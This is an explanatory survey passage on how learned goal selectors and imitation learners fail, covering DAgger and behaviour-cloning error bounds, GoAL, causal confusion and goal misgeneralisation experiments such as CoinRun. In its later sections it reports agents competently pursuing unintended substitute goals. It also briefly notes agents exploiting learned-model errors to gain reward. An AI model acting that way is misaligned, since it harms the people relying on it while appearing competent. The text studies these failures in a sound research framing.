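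The network compares somewhat less well with the planner than those figures suggest. The researchers designed the hard levels to be difficult for the planner. On four of the five ordinary levels, the planner's faster settings produced a solution in under 0.3 seconds, sooner than the network did. The 23% figure also comes from a comparison with planner routes that were reasonable but not necessarily the shortest. On the three levels where the planner found the shortest possible route, the network's route was 48% to 84% longer.

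In IceAndFire, the network needed only 8% fewer moves than random choice. The player has to collect every coin, so only the order matters, and there is much less to gain from choosing well. The planner alone found routes of about the same length, and it found them faster on seven of the nine levels.

The network did worst in Catapults, where only a few sequences of subgoals lead to the exit. It failed every attempt at two of the ordinary levels that random choice sometimes solved. But it solved one hard level in a third of its attempts, while the planner alone found no solution in an hour. Núñez-Molina and colleagues suggest that more training data would help. Still, the difference between the games matters for an agent like the cargo ship. A poor choice of gem only adds a few moves, but in Catapults the planner will competently carry out a bad subgoal even when it is fatal.

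*A Proposal to Integrate Deep Q-Learning with Automated Planning* (Núñez-Molina, Vellido and colleagues, 2021) continued the work. A later version of the system, trained on 200 BoulderDash levels, produced routes only 9% longer than the planner's. The researchers also trained a deep Q-learning agent that chose individual moves instead of subgoals. It had ten times as many training examples but completed only one of 11 test levels, and that level only once in ten attempts. It took 1,165 moves, compared with an average of 52 for the subgoal agent. Choosing subgoals and leaving the moves to a planner therefore made learning far easier.

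### A new game needs new training

The method worked to some extent in all three games, but the researchers trained a separate network for each one. They did not test whether a network trained on BoulderDash could choose coins in IceAndFire. The results show that the learned choices carry over to new levels of the same game, which have the same kinds of object and the same rules, but they do not show whether the choices carry over to a new game.

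Each new game requires new training, and someone also has to write a formal description of its rules for the planner and list the types of object that count as subgoals. Núñez-Molina and colleagues hoped to generate this description automatically and have the agent learn to formulate its own subgoals. They also used versions of the games with no element of chance, so a planned route always worked.

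### What people still supply

With Q-learning, an expert no longer has to name the right goal in each situation, but these systems still contain a lot of human knowledge.

| | LGDA | GDA-C | Subgoal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Five tactics written by people | States reached in earlier games | Objects of types listed by people, and the exit |
| How to reach a goal | Policies supplied with the goals | Learned, using actions listed by people | A planner with hand-written rules |
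| Reward | Game score | Difference in hit points | Number of moves, with a penalty and a bonus |
| State | Number of units of each type | Features chosen for each type of unit | Map of the level |
| Training experience | Five scripted opponents | Five scripted opponents | Random play on prepared levels |

The state description limits what an agent can learn, whatever the reward. LGDA describes the state with ten numbers that don't include where the units are or how badly they are injured, so it can't learn to retreat when its knights are nearly dead. Jaidee and colleagues found that this description worked surprisingly well, but only on maps without obstacles, where the agent could see every enemy unit and neither side could produce more units.

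GDA-C's reward is just as limiting, because it counts only the hit points of the two sides. A cargo ship that learned from it would ignore distress calls from any vessel that belonged to neither side.

Even with a better reward, the agent has to meet distress calls in training, and sometimes respond to them, to learn the value of rescue. Suppose one voyage in 100 includes a distress call, the agent currently prefers delivery, and it picks between the two goals at random 10% of the time. It will then attempt a rescue at one distress call in 20, or about once in 2,000 voyages. If that attempt fails because of bad weather, the agent's estimate of the value of rescue will drop, and it may not try again for another 2,000 voyages.

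## What happens in situations the training data did not cover

After one failed rescue in 2,000 voyages, a Q-learning agent has almost no evidence about what a rescue is worth. It still has an estimate of that value, and it will choose a goal at the next distress call. Other learned goal selectors also tend to return a goal in situations unlike anything in their training. An agent that learned by imitation has a further problem, because its own mistakes can lead it into such situations.

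### A fire in the hold

Suppose the cargo ship was trained on voyages with calm weather, storms and distress calls, and can choose among delivery, shelter and giving aid. On its first real voyage, a fire breaks out in the hold. A human captain would fight the fire. The ship doesn't have that goal, so the best it can do is choose shelter and head for a harbour with a fire crew.

A nearest-neighbour selector, which copies the goal of the most similar stored case, would compare the fire with the cases below. The numbers are invented, and the distance is again the sum of the differences in each column.

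| | Wind (knots) | Hold temperature (°C) | Distress calls | Stored goal | Distance from the fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 12 | 300 | 0 | – | – |
| Calm case | 10 | 20 | 0 | Delivery | 282 |
| Distress case | 10 | 20 | 1 | Aid | 283 |
| Storm case | 50 | 20 | 0 | Shelter | 318 |

The selector chooses delivery because 282 is the smallest distance, even if no situation in training was more than 10 away from its nearest case. The hold temperature is the only number that matters, but it doesn't affect the choice because it adds 280 to all three distances. The light wind determines the choice instead, so the ship keeps sailing while its cargo burns. T-ARTUE would treat a poor match as a reason to ask its expert, but a plain nearest-neighbour search accepts the nearest case however distant it is.

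A Q-table has a different weakness, in that it learns nothing about situations the agent never encounters. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists the initial values among the inputs to Q-learning, and the algorithm changes the entry for a choice in a given situation only when the agent makes that choice there. If the ship has never had a hot hold, all three entries for that situation still have their starting values. If these are all zero, the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties, and it could simply take the first goal in the list.

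Starting values can still affect the agent's choice after it has a little experience. Suppose the ship had one small fire in training, continued its delivery and lost points. The entry for delivery is now negative, while the entries for shelter and aid are still zero. The agent will avoid delivery next time, but it has no basis for choosing between the other two. Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to become correct only if the agent keeps trying every choice in every situation forever.

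A neural network gives every goal a score even in situations it was not trained on, because it calculates the scores from whatever numbers it receives. Suppose the hold temperature stayed between 15 and 25 degrees in training, and the network learned a weight that adds 0.02 to the score for delivery for each degree above 20. In training, this could change the probability of delivery by only about two percentage points, so the training data would not have corrected it. At 300 degrees, the same weight adds 5.6 to the score. If the three goals would otherwise have had equal scores, the network now gives delivery a probability of 99.3%.

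Larger networks are harder to work out by hand, but they can make the same kind of error. Burnwal and colleagues warn that a policy trained by behaviour cloning may "hallucinate actions" in states missing from its demonstrations. The ability to return answers for new inputs also makes networks useful, and the BoulderDash network chose gems well on levels it had never seen. But a designer can't tell from a probability of 99% whether the network has generalised correctly. The other two selectors give a designer something that could be checked, either a distance of 282 or a table entry with no visits.

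None of the three can choose to fight the fire. The stored cases don't contain that goal, the table has no entry for it, and the network can only divide its 100% among the goals it was built with. EISBot's arithmetic is slightly more flexible, because adding an expert's change to the agent's own state can produce a goal that no expert reached. But it can only combine quantities already in the state description. Adding "fight the fire" to the list would help only if the planner also had a way to fight fires and the training included situations where that was the goal to choose.

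### Why the highest Q-value is often too high

An agent that chooses the goal with the highest Q-value tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose three goals are each worth 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The highest estimate is 15 unless all three are too low, which has a probability of one in eight, so it averages 13.75 even though each individual estimate is right on average. With ten goals, the highest estimate averages almost exactly 15.

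The effect is largest where the agent has the least experience. Suppose a delivery is worth 50, and the agent has made so many deliveries that its estimate is within 2 points of that. Sheltering in an unfamiliar bay is worth 20, but the agent's estimate is equally likely to be 40 points too high or 40 points too low. Half the time the agent estimates the bay at 60, so it chooses the bay over a delivery worth more than twice as much.

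An agent that acts while it learns can correct this error by going to the bay, earning little reward, and lowering its estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records never goes there during training, so its estimate stays at 60. Q-learning also updates the value of each choice using the highest estimate for the next one, so the error spreads to every choice that leads towards the bay.

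A planner that relies on a learned model of the world can have the same problem. Gammelli and colleagues warn that an agent may exploit errors in such a model to get high rewards, with possibly catastrophic results.

### How one mistake leads to more

An imitator can get into unfamiliar situations through its own choices as well as through outside events. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) gives the example of a learner that steers a car from camera images. A human driver stays near the middle of the road, so nearly all the training images show the view from there. Sooner or later the learner steers slightly wrong and the car moves off-centre. The image is now less familiar, so the learner is more likely to make another error, which takes the car still closer to the edge.

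Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal this problem. Bagnell describes a learner for a driving game that predicted the human's steering about as well on new recordings as on its training recordings, but still drove off the road. The new recordings did not reveal the problem because they also showed a human driving in the middle of the road.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a task, and let each decision cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate, measured on the states that the expert visits and averaged over the T decisions. The argument goes as follows:

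1. Until its first mistake, the learner makes the same choices as the expert and visits the same states. The chance that the first mistake comes at decision t is therefore no more than ε_t, the error rate at that decision on the expert's states.
2. After the mistake, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, where its error rate could be anything. In the worst case, every remaining decision costs 1, which adds up to at most T.
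3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_T). The error rates add up to Tε, so the total is T × Tε.

If J is the expected total cost, π the learner's policy and π* the expert's, this gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If each mistake cost only 1 and led to no others, the extra cost would be Tε. The additional factor of T comes from the agent never getting back on course after a mistake. Ross and Bagnell also constructed a task in which the cost grows quadratically, so no proof could remove the T² for all tasks.

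### DAgger

If the learner fails because it never saw how to recover, one remedy is to let it make mistakes in training and have the expert label the states it reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on demonstrations by the expert.
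2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states. The learner does not carry out these answers.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

T-ARTUE's expert criticism has the same advantage, because the expert comments on situations that the agent's own choices created. DAgger differs in that it queries the expert about every state, even when the learner seems sure.

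The bound for DAgger needs one more quantity. Let u be the most that a single wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a series of runs in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. When t is 0, this is the expert's run, and when t is T, it is the learner's. Each step from one run to the next hands one more decision to the learner, in a state the learner itself has reached. This adds at most u, and only if the learner and the expert disagree there. Adding up all T steps gives

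J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states. If u stays small as tasks get longer, the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². DAgger's full guarantee also includes a term for imperfect training, which shrinks as the number of rounds increases. It promises that at least one of the policies trained along the way will be good, which is why the last step includes a test.

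The value of u depends on whether mistakes can be reversed. If the cargo ship sails past a drifting lifeboat, but an expert who takes over at the next decision can turn back in time, u is small. If the lifeboat sinks first, no later decision can make up for the mistake. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reports that this quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can question the expert.

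Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering, and they trained a simple linear formula to predict it from a shrunken image of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With ordinary behaviour cloning, extra laps driven by the person made no difference, and by Bagnell's account the kart fell three or four times per lap. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

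In the second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because none of the expert's recordings showed how to get out of that position. DAgger's player also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then labelled those positions. It eventually travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of about 4,250 for a complete stage.

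In a third test, the learner read handwritten words, using its guess for each letter to help identify the next. DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong guess changes a small part of the next input, while a wrong turn in a racing game changes the whole view. The benefit of DAgger therefore depends on how much the learner's mistakes change what it sees next.

DAgger does not help with the fire. It collects labels only in states that the learner reaches during training, so if no training voyage includes a fire, it collects no labels for how to respond to one.

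### 100 actions or five goals

These bounds suggest an advantage for agents that choose goals. Suppose a voyage takes 100 actions, which can be divided into five goals of 20 actions each, and the error rate is 0.1% in both cases. The last row assumes that u is 2 and leaves out DAgger's term for imperfect training.

| | 100 action choices | 5 goal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one mistake at a constant 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
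| Worst-case extra cost for behaviour cloning, T²ε | 10 | 0.025 |
| The same, as a share of the highest possible cost | 10% | 0.5% |
| Extra cost for DAgger, uTε | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The goal chooser's real advantage is a factor of 20, as the third row shows. The second row gives a factor of 400 because it counts spoiled decisions, and one wrong goal can spoil 20 actions. Counted in actions, the goal chooser's 0.025 becomes 0.5.

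Even that factor depends on generous assumptions. The planner has to carry out every goal perfectly. The agent also has to stick to each goal for 20 actions, so it responds more slowly if a distress call comes in just after it has chosen one. The most doubtful assumption is that both error rates are 0.1%. Deciding whether to abandon a delivery may be much harder than deciding whether to turn slightly to port, and the agent has fewer examples of goals to learn from, since each recorded voyage contains 100 actions but only five goals. If the error rate for goals were 2%, the advantage would disappear.

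Robotics researchers have studied a similar idea called action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) points out that fewer decisions reduce accumulated error only if the error rate stays the same. It also shows that a policy can get the same reduction by predicting the expert's actions from earlier states, without making fewer decisions. Some of the benefit attributed to fewer decisions may therefore have another cause.

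The same work proves that errors can grow even faster than T², doubling with each step. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who count each choice as right or wrong and cap the penalty for it at 1. A robot arm never moves exactly as the expert does, and in an unstable task a tiny difference can keep growing.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

For more than a decade, the T² bound was a standard reason to prefer methods like DAgger over simple recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under common conditions behaviour cloning does much better than the bound suggests. In their analysis the learner minimises the log loss, which adds up

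log (1 ÷ π(a | x))

over every state x and expert action a in the recordings. The loss is small when the policy gives the expert's action a high probability, and most neural networks that imitate already train this way.

If n is the number of demonstrations, R the largest possible total reward for a run, and |Π| the number of policies the learner could end up with, the shortfall compared with the expert is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

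8R × log(2|Π| ÷ δ) ÷ n

The bound does not depend on the number of decisions in a voyage. To see why, suppose the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, and the learner discards every candidate policy that disagrees with a recording. A candidate that would make at least one mistake in 10% of voyages has a 90% chance of agreeing with one recorded voyage, but only a 0.003% chance of agreeing with 100. These probabilities are the same whether a voyage contains five decisions or 500. The older argument bounded the error rate for single decisions and then multiplied it by the worst possible damage, while this one directly bounds the chance of a mistake anywhere in the voyage.

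The result depends on the conditions. The table shows how, for an expert who is always consistent, the number of demonstrations needed to limit the shortfall to a given size grows with the number of decisions.

| | One policy for the whole task | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total reward, such as success or failure | No growth | Linear |
| Reward at every decision | Linear | Quadratic |

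Nearly all practical systems are in the left-hand column because they use one network throughout. Foster and colleagues tested this case with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Once they had scaled the rewards to be comparable, the learner's shortfall did not increase with longer tasks.

However, if the expert sometimes chooses differently in the same state, the quadratic growth can return when rewards come at every decision, even with one network. The shortfall also shrinks more slowly as demonstrations accumulate. Reducing it by a factor of ten can take ten times as many demonstrations with a consistent expert, but 100 times as many with an inconsistent one.

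The condition most likely to fail in practice is that one of the learner's candidate policies matches the expert exactly. It can fail when the expert has information the learner lacks. For example, a captain hears a tremor in a voice on the radio, while the agent may get only the fact that someone called. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined tasks where the learner can observe only part of the situation, and found that behaviour cloning did much worse on longer tasks, while DAgger's performance dropped less. Comparing this result with the experiments by Foster and colleagues suggests that errors may accumulate mainly because the learner can't represent the expert's policy, more than because it has too little data.

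This may also explain what happened in the racing game. A linear formula working from a tiny image could not reproduce a human's steering exactly, so extra laps could not remove its errors. A learner like this will always make some mistakes, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that it has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. In the racing game, a small steering error was tolerable in the middle of the track but not at the edge.

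### How much expert data, and how good

A large collection of recordings can still leave out what the agent needs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a robot can imitate its demonstrations with low error and still fail if they do not cover the states it will meet. Burnwal and colleagues think that ample demonstrations can solve the problem, though collecting them is expensive. The extra laps in the racing game did not solve it, but they were nearly identical, so that result may not contradict their view. More recordings help if they contain something new, such as an expert recovering from a skid.

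Covering rare events takes a lot of data. If one voyage in 100 includes a distress call, 100 recorded voyages have a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes about 300 to bring that chance below 5%. An event that happens once in 10,000 voyages would take about 30,000 recordings for the same odds. Ordinary recordings may never cover situations that competent experts avoid, no matter how many are collected.

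The expert can also be wrong. Even a perfect copy of flawed demonstrations reproduces the flaws, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, asked what it would take to do better and learn the policy that the expert follows when not making mistakes. In their model, the expert makes the intended choice with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks from some distribution of errors. They proved that the number of recordings needed can grow in proportion to

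(1 ÷ (1 − η))^(H + 2)

where H is the number of decisions. With mistakes on 5% of decisions, this factor is about 1.4 for five goals but 187 for 100 actions. To learn the right choice late in a voyage from recordings, the learner needs voyages that were still on the right course by then. Only 0.6% of 100-action voyages would contain no mistakes, compared with 77% of five-goal voyages. This is a better argument for learning goals than the comparison based on T², though it again assumes that experts make mistakes equally often at both levels.

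A learner that can question the same unreliable expert avoids the exponential growth. It can return to a state and ask again, and the expert's earlier mistakes no longer determine which states it can ask about. Sriraman and colleagues tested this with language models that learned arithmetic and school mathematics from error-prone teachers. Their interactive method did much better than learning from fixed examples when the teacher made mistakes, and about as well when the teacher was reliable.

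The method needs the expert's errors to vary. When the expert's error rate is unknown, the proof requires that the expert be more likely to make the right choice than any particular wrong one. If an officer always recommends continuing the delivery when a rescue is needed, asking a hundred times will produce the same wrong answer.

### Asking for a demonstration of one goal

DAgger asks the expert about every state, and full demonstrations repeat many things the agent can already do. Bougie and Ichise (2022), in *Goal-Driven Active Learning*, reduce this work with a method in which the agent asks for short demonstrations of particular goals. They call these goal-driven demonstrations. The method, GoAL, repeats five steps:

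1. The agent tries to reach a goal and records the attempt.
2. It estimates its confidence. If it is struggling, it chooses a goal and asks the expert to show how to reach it.
3. The program relabels parts of the demonstration to generate more examples from it.
4. A separate network, the imitator, learns to copy the expert from these examples.
5. The agent's own policy learns from reward as usual, with an added penalty for departing from the demonstrated behaviour.

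The penalty would normally limit the agent to the expert's level. GoAL therefore uses Q-values to filter out the parts of a demonstration where the expert's action seems worse than the agent's. This lets the agent outperform the expert, but an overestimated Q-value could make GoAL discard good parts of a demonstration.

Suppose the cargo ship can already navigate and avoid storms but keeps failing to come alongside another vessel in a swell. In a full demonstration, the expert would sail from port to port, and only a few minutes in the middle would be useful. With GoAL, the ship would request a demonstration of only the approach to the vessel.

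Bougie and Ichise tested GoAL on eight simulated robot tasks, including turning a block, an egg and a pen in a robot hand. On most tasks, it learned faster or scored higher than earlier imitation methods, and its lead was large when every method had the same small number of demonstrations. Adding random noise to the demonstrations did only limited harm. The agent could also reach goals that the demonstrations had not covered, with a slight loss in performance.

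But those new goals belonged to the same tasks, so they tested a much smaller change than a new kind of emergency would. With GoAL, as with HuGE, an agent learns how to reach a goal, not which one to choose. GoAL also relies on the agent's own confidence, as T-ARTUE does, so a ship whose network assigns 99% confidence to continuing the delivery may not ask for anything when the fire starts.

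## When the training data fit more than one goal

The cargo ship failed to deal with the fire in its hold because its training included nothing like a fire. But it can also fail at a rescue, even after training on hundreds of them. Suppose that in every training voyage with a distress call, the vessel in distress had lost its engine and lay still, while every other vessel nearby was under way. A ship that learned to help vessels in distress and a ship that learned to go to whichever vessel had stopped would both have gone to the right place every time. They would have made the same choices and earned the same reward, so nothing in the training data favours one goal over the other.

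Then a ferry catches fire near an anchored fishing boat and calls for help with its engines still running. The ship that learned to go to stopped vessels plots a good course, avoids the shallows and pulls up beside the fishing boat instead of the ferry. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

### A formal definition

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the failure in terms of R, the reward the designers used in training, and R′, the reward the agent appears to maximise in the new environment. The agent misgeneralises its goal if it scores badly on R because it is capably pursuing R′.

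Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this more precise. Let U be the training objective and V some other objective. Training is ambiguous between them if, under all the training conditions, the policies that maximise U are exactly the policies that maximise V. An agent misgeneralises its goal under new conditions if:

1. its policy is optimal by U under all the training conditions, and
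2. its policy is optimal by V under the new conditions, but far from optimal by U.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method can produce an agent that misgeneralises if the method could produce any agent that is optimal in training, and if training doesn't distinguish a goal U from a goal V that differs badly from U elsewhere. An agent that maximises U in training and V everywhere else performs perfectly in training, so a method that selects agents only by their training performance can't rule it out.

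The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it is likely. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and they may favour the intended one. But more data of the same kind won't distinguish between the two goals. A thousand more rescues of stopped vessels would fit both goals as well as the first hundred did, and both ships would get perfect scores in a test on new voyages of that kind.

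### Why a good planner doesn't help

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which separates this failure from a loss of capability. If the cargo ship went to the fishing boat because smoke had blinded its sensors and it could not have found the ferry, that would be a failure of capability.

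An agent with a separate planner easily meets this condition. The planner could have taken the ship to the ferry if the goal selector had selected that goal. Improving the planner makes the ship less likely to run aground and so more likely to reach the wrong vessel. For the people on the ferry, both outcomes are the same. But reaching the wrong vessel is worse if the ship does damage there, for example by taking the fishing boat in tow and dragging it off its anchor. This is why Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation can be more dangerous than incompetence.

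The rest of the goal-driven autonomy cycle does not catch the mistake. The planner predicted that the ship would arrive beside the fishing boat, so there is no discrepancy when it does. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose their own targets and use an estimator to reject some of the bad ones, including targets they can't reach. That check would help if the goal selector chose a vessel on the far side of a sandbank, but the ship can reach the fishing boat.

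### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in video games that generate a new level each time. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

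The agent sometimes collected the coin anyway, because the coin was on its path. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and then made the coin invisible. The agent's score hardly changed, which is strong evidence that it was not looking for the coin.

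Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent, instead of pursuing the coin, was heading for the wall or just heading right. When they let it pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The agent had two parts: an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The actor and the critic had trained together on the same reward but learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone who inspected the critic to learn the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

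In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth collecting every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In those levels, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, not just as a means of opening chests.

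Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the real one, because it depends on simpler features or comes up more often. Keys fit this description, since the agent picks up a key before every chest it opens. The substitute is also more likely to survive training if the situations that expose it are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves this for training that approximately maximises average reward. Suppose one training voyage in 1,000 includes both a moving vessel in distress and a stopped vessel that needs no help, and that a ship loses 100 points for going to the wrong one. The average loss is 0.1 points per voyage. If a typical voyage earns 20 points, a ship with the wrong goal still gets 99.5% of the best possible score. More varied training levels made the failure much rarer in CoinRun, but the designers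 knew which feature to vary.

### The guide who visits the wrong targets

Shah and colleagues found another example in an agent that a different team had built. The agent moved through a three-dimensional world and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could see the rewards it had received. During training, a guide sometimes visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the guide and to remember the order once the guide was gone.

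The researchers then replaced the guide with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it around the obstacles, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could see the penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop following the guide and work out the order by itself.

For comparison, the researchers turned the original agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of competence did much less harm than following the bad guide, which leads to a large negative score. An agent that does nothing useful here usually scores 0 or 1.

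Any agent that learns from an expert faces a version of this ambiguity. "Do what the expert does" and "do what the expert is trying to do" lead to the same choices as long as the expert is right. An agent that has only seen experts make the right choices has no evidence about which goal it should have learned.

An agent can also create the new situation itself by succeeding. Shah and colleagues designed a grid game in which an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were the priority. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. It still gathered some apples, but fewer than an agent trained on 200-step games. A goal selector could easily make the same mistake. For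 example, a ship trained on short voyages through bad weather might keep ranking shelter above delivery long after the storm had passed.

In most of these experiments, the researchers designed the situations to separate the goals. The experiments prove that the failure happens but, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, provide little information about how often it would happen in practice.

### Copying the wrong cause

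An imitator can also learn the wrong reason for an expert's choice. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't stop for pedestrians. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

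More information can therefore make a learned policy worse. De Haan and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from an earlier experiment by other researchers, who trained two identical networks to drive in a realistic video game, giving only one a record of where the car had recently been. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the expert's choices, so lower is better.

| | With the car's history | Without it |
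|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted the expert's actions better but drove much worse. De Haan and colleagues got a similar result in Pong when they displayed the player's previous move on the screen.

A goal selector could make this mistake too. Suppose the cargo ship's records include whether the rescue crew is standing by. Human captains call out the crew as soon as they decide to help another vessel, so the crew's status predicts the goal of giving aid better than the distress call does. A selector that learned to rely on the crew's status would choose to give aid only when the crew was already standing by, so with no captain aboard to call them out, it would never choose to give aid.

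To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a network on the recordings while hiding a random selection of its inputs each time, so that this one network contained a version of the policy for every possible selection. They then let different versions play and used the scores to work out which inputs mattered. In two simple control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. They also tried asking the expert about the states where the versions disagreed most. In the same two tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in one and tens of thousands in the other to do as well, but the questions did not help in the Atari games. The method also works best when each input represents one thing, such as a light or a pedestrian, and a camera does not provide inputs in that form.

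Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem is causal confusion and how much comes from the agent's own accumulating errors. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Their robots learn small corrections from a human operator, using a network that predicts the difference between the operator's action and the one the robot had planned. If the network is given the planned action, it can cancel out the plan and try to learn the operator's whole action from scratch, which is much harder. Guo and colleagues therefore removed the planned action from the inputs. After two hours of human corrections, their robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

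### Predicting which goal an agent will carry over

If the training data fit several goals, something other than the data must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined such preferences systematically and tried to predict them from the agent's training.

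Their agents moved through small mazes, seen from above as images, and learned to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, then gave copies a second round of training on another object. This produced 108 agents. For the test, they put two objects in the maze, some with colours and shapes that no agent had been trained to reach, and recorded which one each agent went to first. They ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs.

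An agent's choices between two unfamiliar objects were largely consistent, even though nothing in training determined what it should do with them. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time.

Several patterns explained much of what the agents preferred:

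- Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds.
- Old preferences survived new training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds.
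- A feature shared by both training objects became more attractive, and the new feature that came with it became less attractive than it would otherwise have been.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Features that are easier to learn get a larger share of the increase.

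To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the fixed level is 6, all values start at 0, and a cross gains value twice as fast as red or a diamond.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Red diamond only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 4 | 2 | 4 |

In the third row, the agent begins its second round with a value of 3 for red, so a red cross is already worth 3 and needs only 3 more. Training adds 1 of this to red and 2 to the cross. The agent is now good at reaching red crosses, but given a blue diamond and a blue cross, it tends to choose the diamond, even though its most recent training was on crosses. In the last row, the same two rounds of training in the opposite order produce an agent that prefers the cross.

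The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another, and it has 57 adjustable numbers. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The table shows how often the model and two simpler versions correctly predicted which object an agent preferred, again leaving out near-ties. The last column ignores attempts in which the agent reached neither object.

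| Model | All attempts | Attempts that reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Ignores the order of training | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Uses only the last round of training | 77.28% | 71.69% |

An agent's earlier training therefore matters a great deal, but the order matters much less, though it has a large effect in some cases. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one round of training, but it also made useful predictions about agents with two. This is the best evidence so far that people can predict which goal an agent will carry over without first testing that agent.

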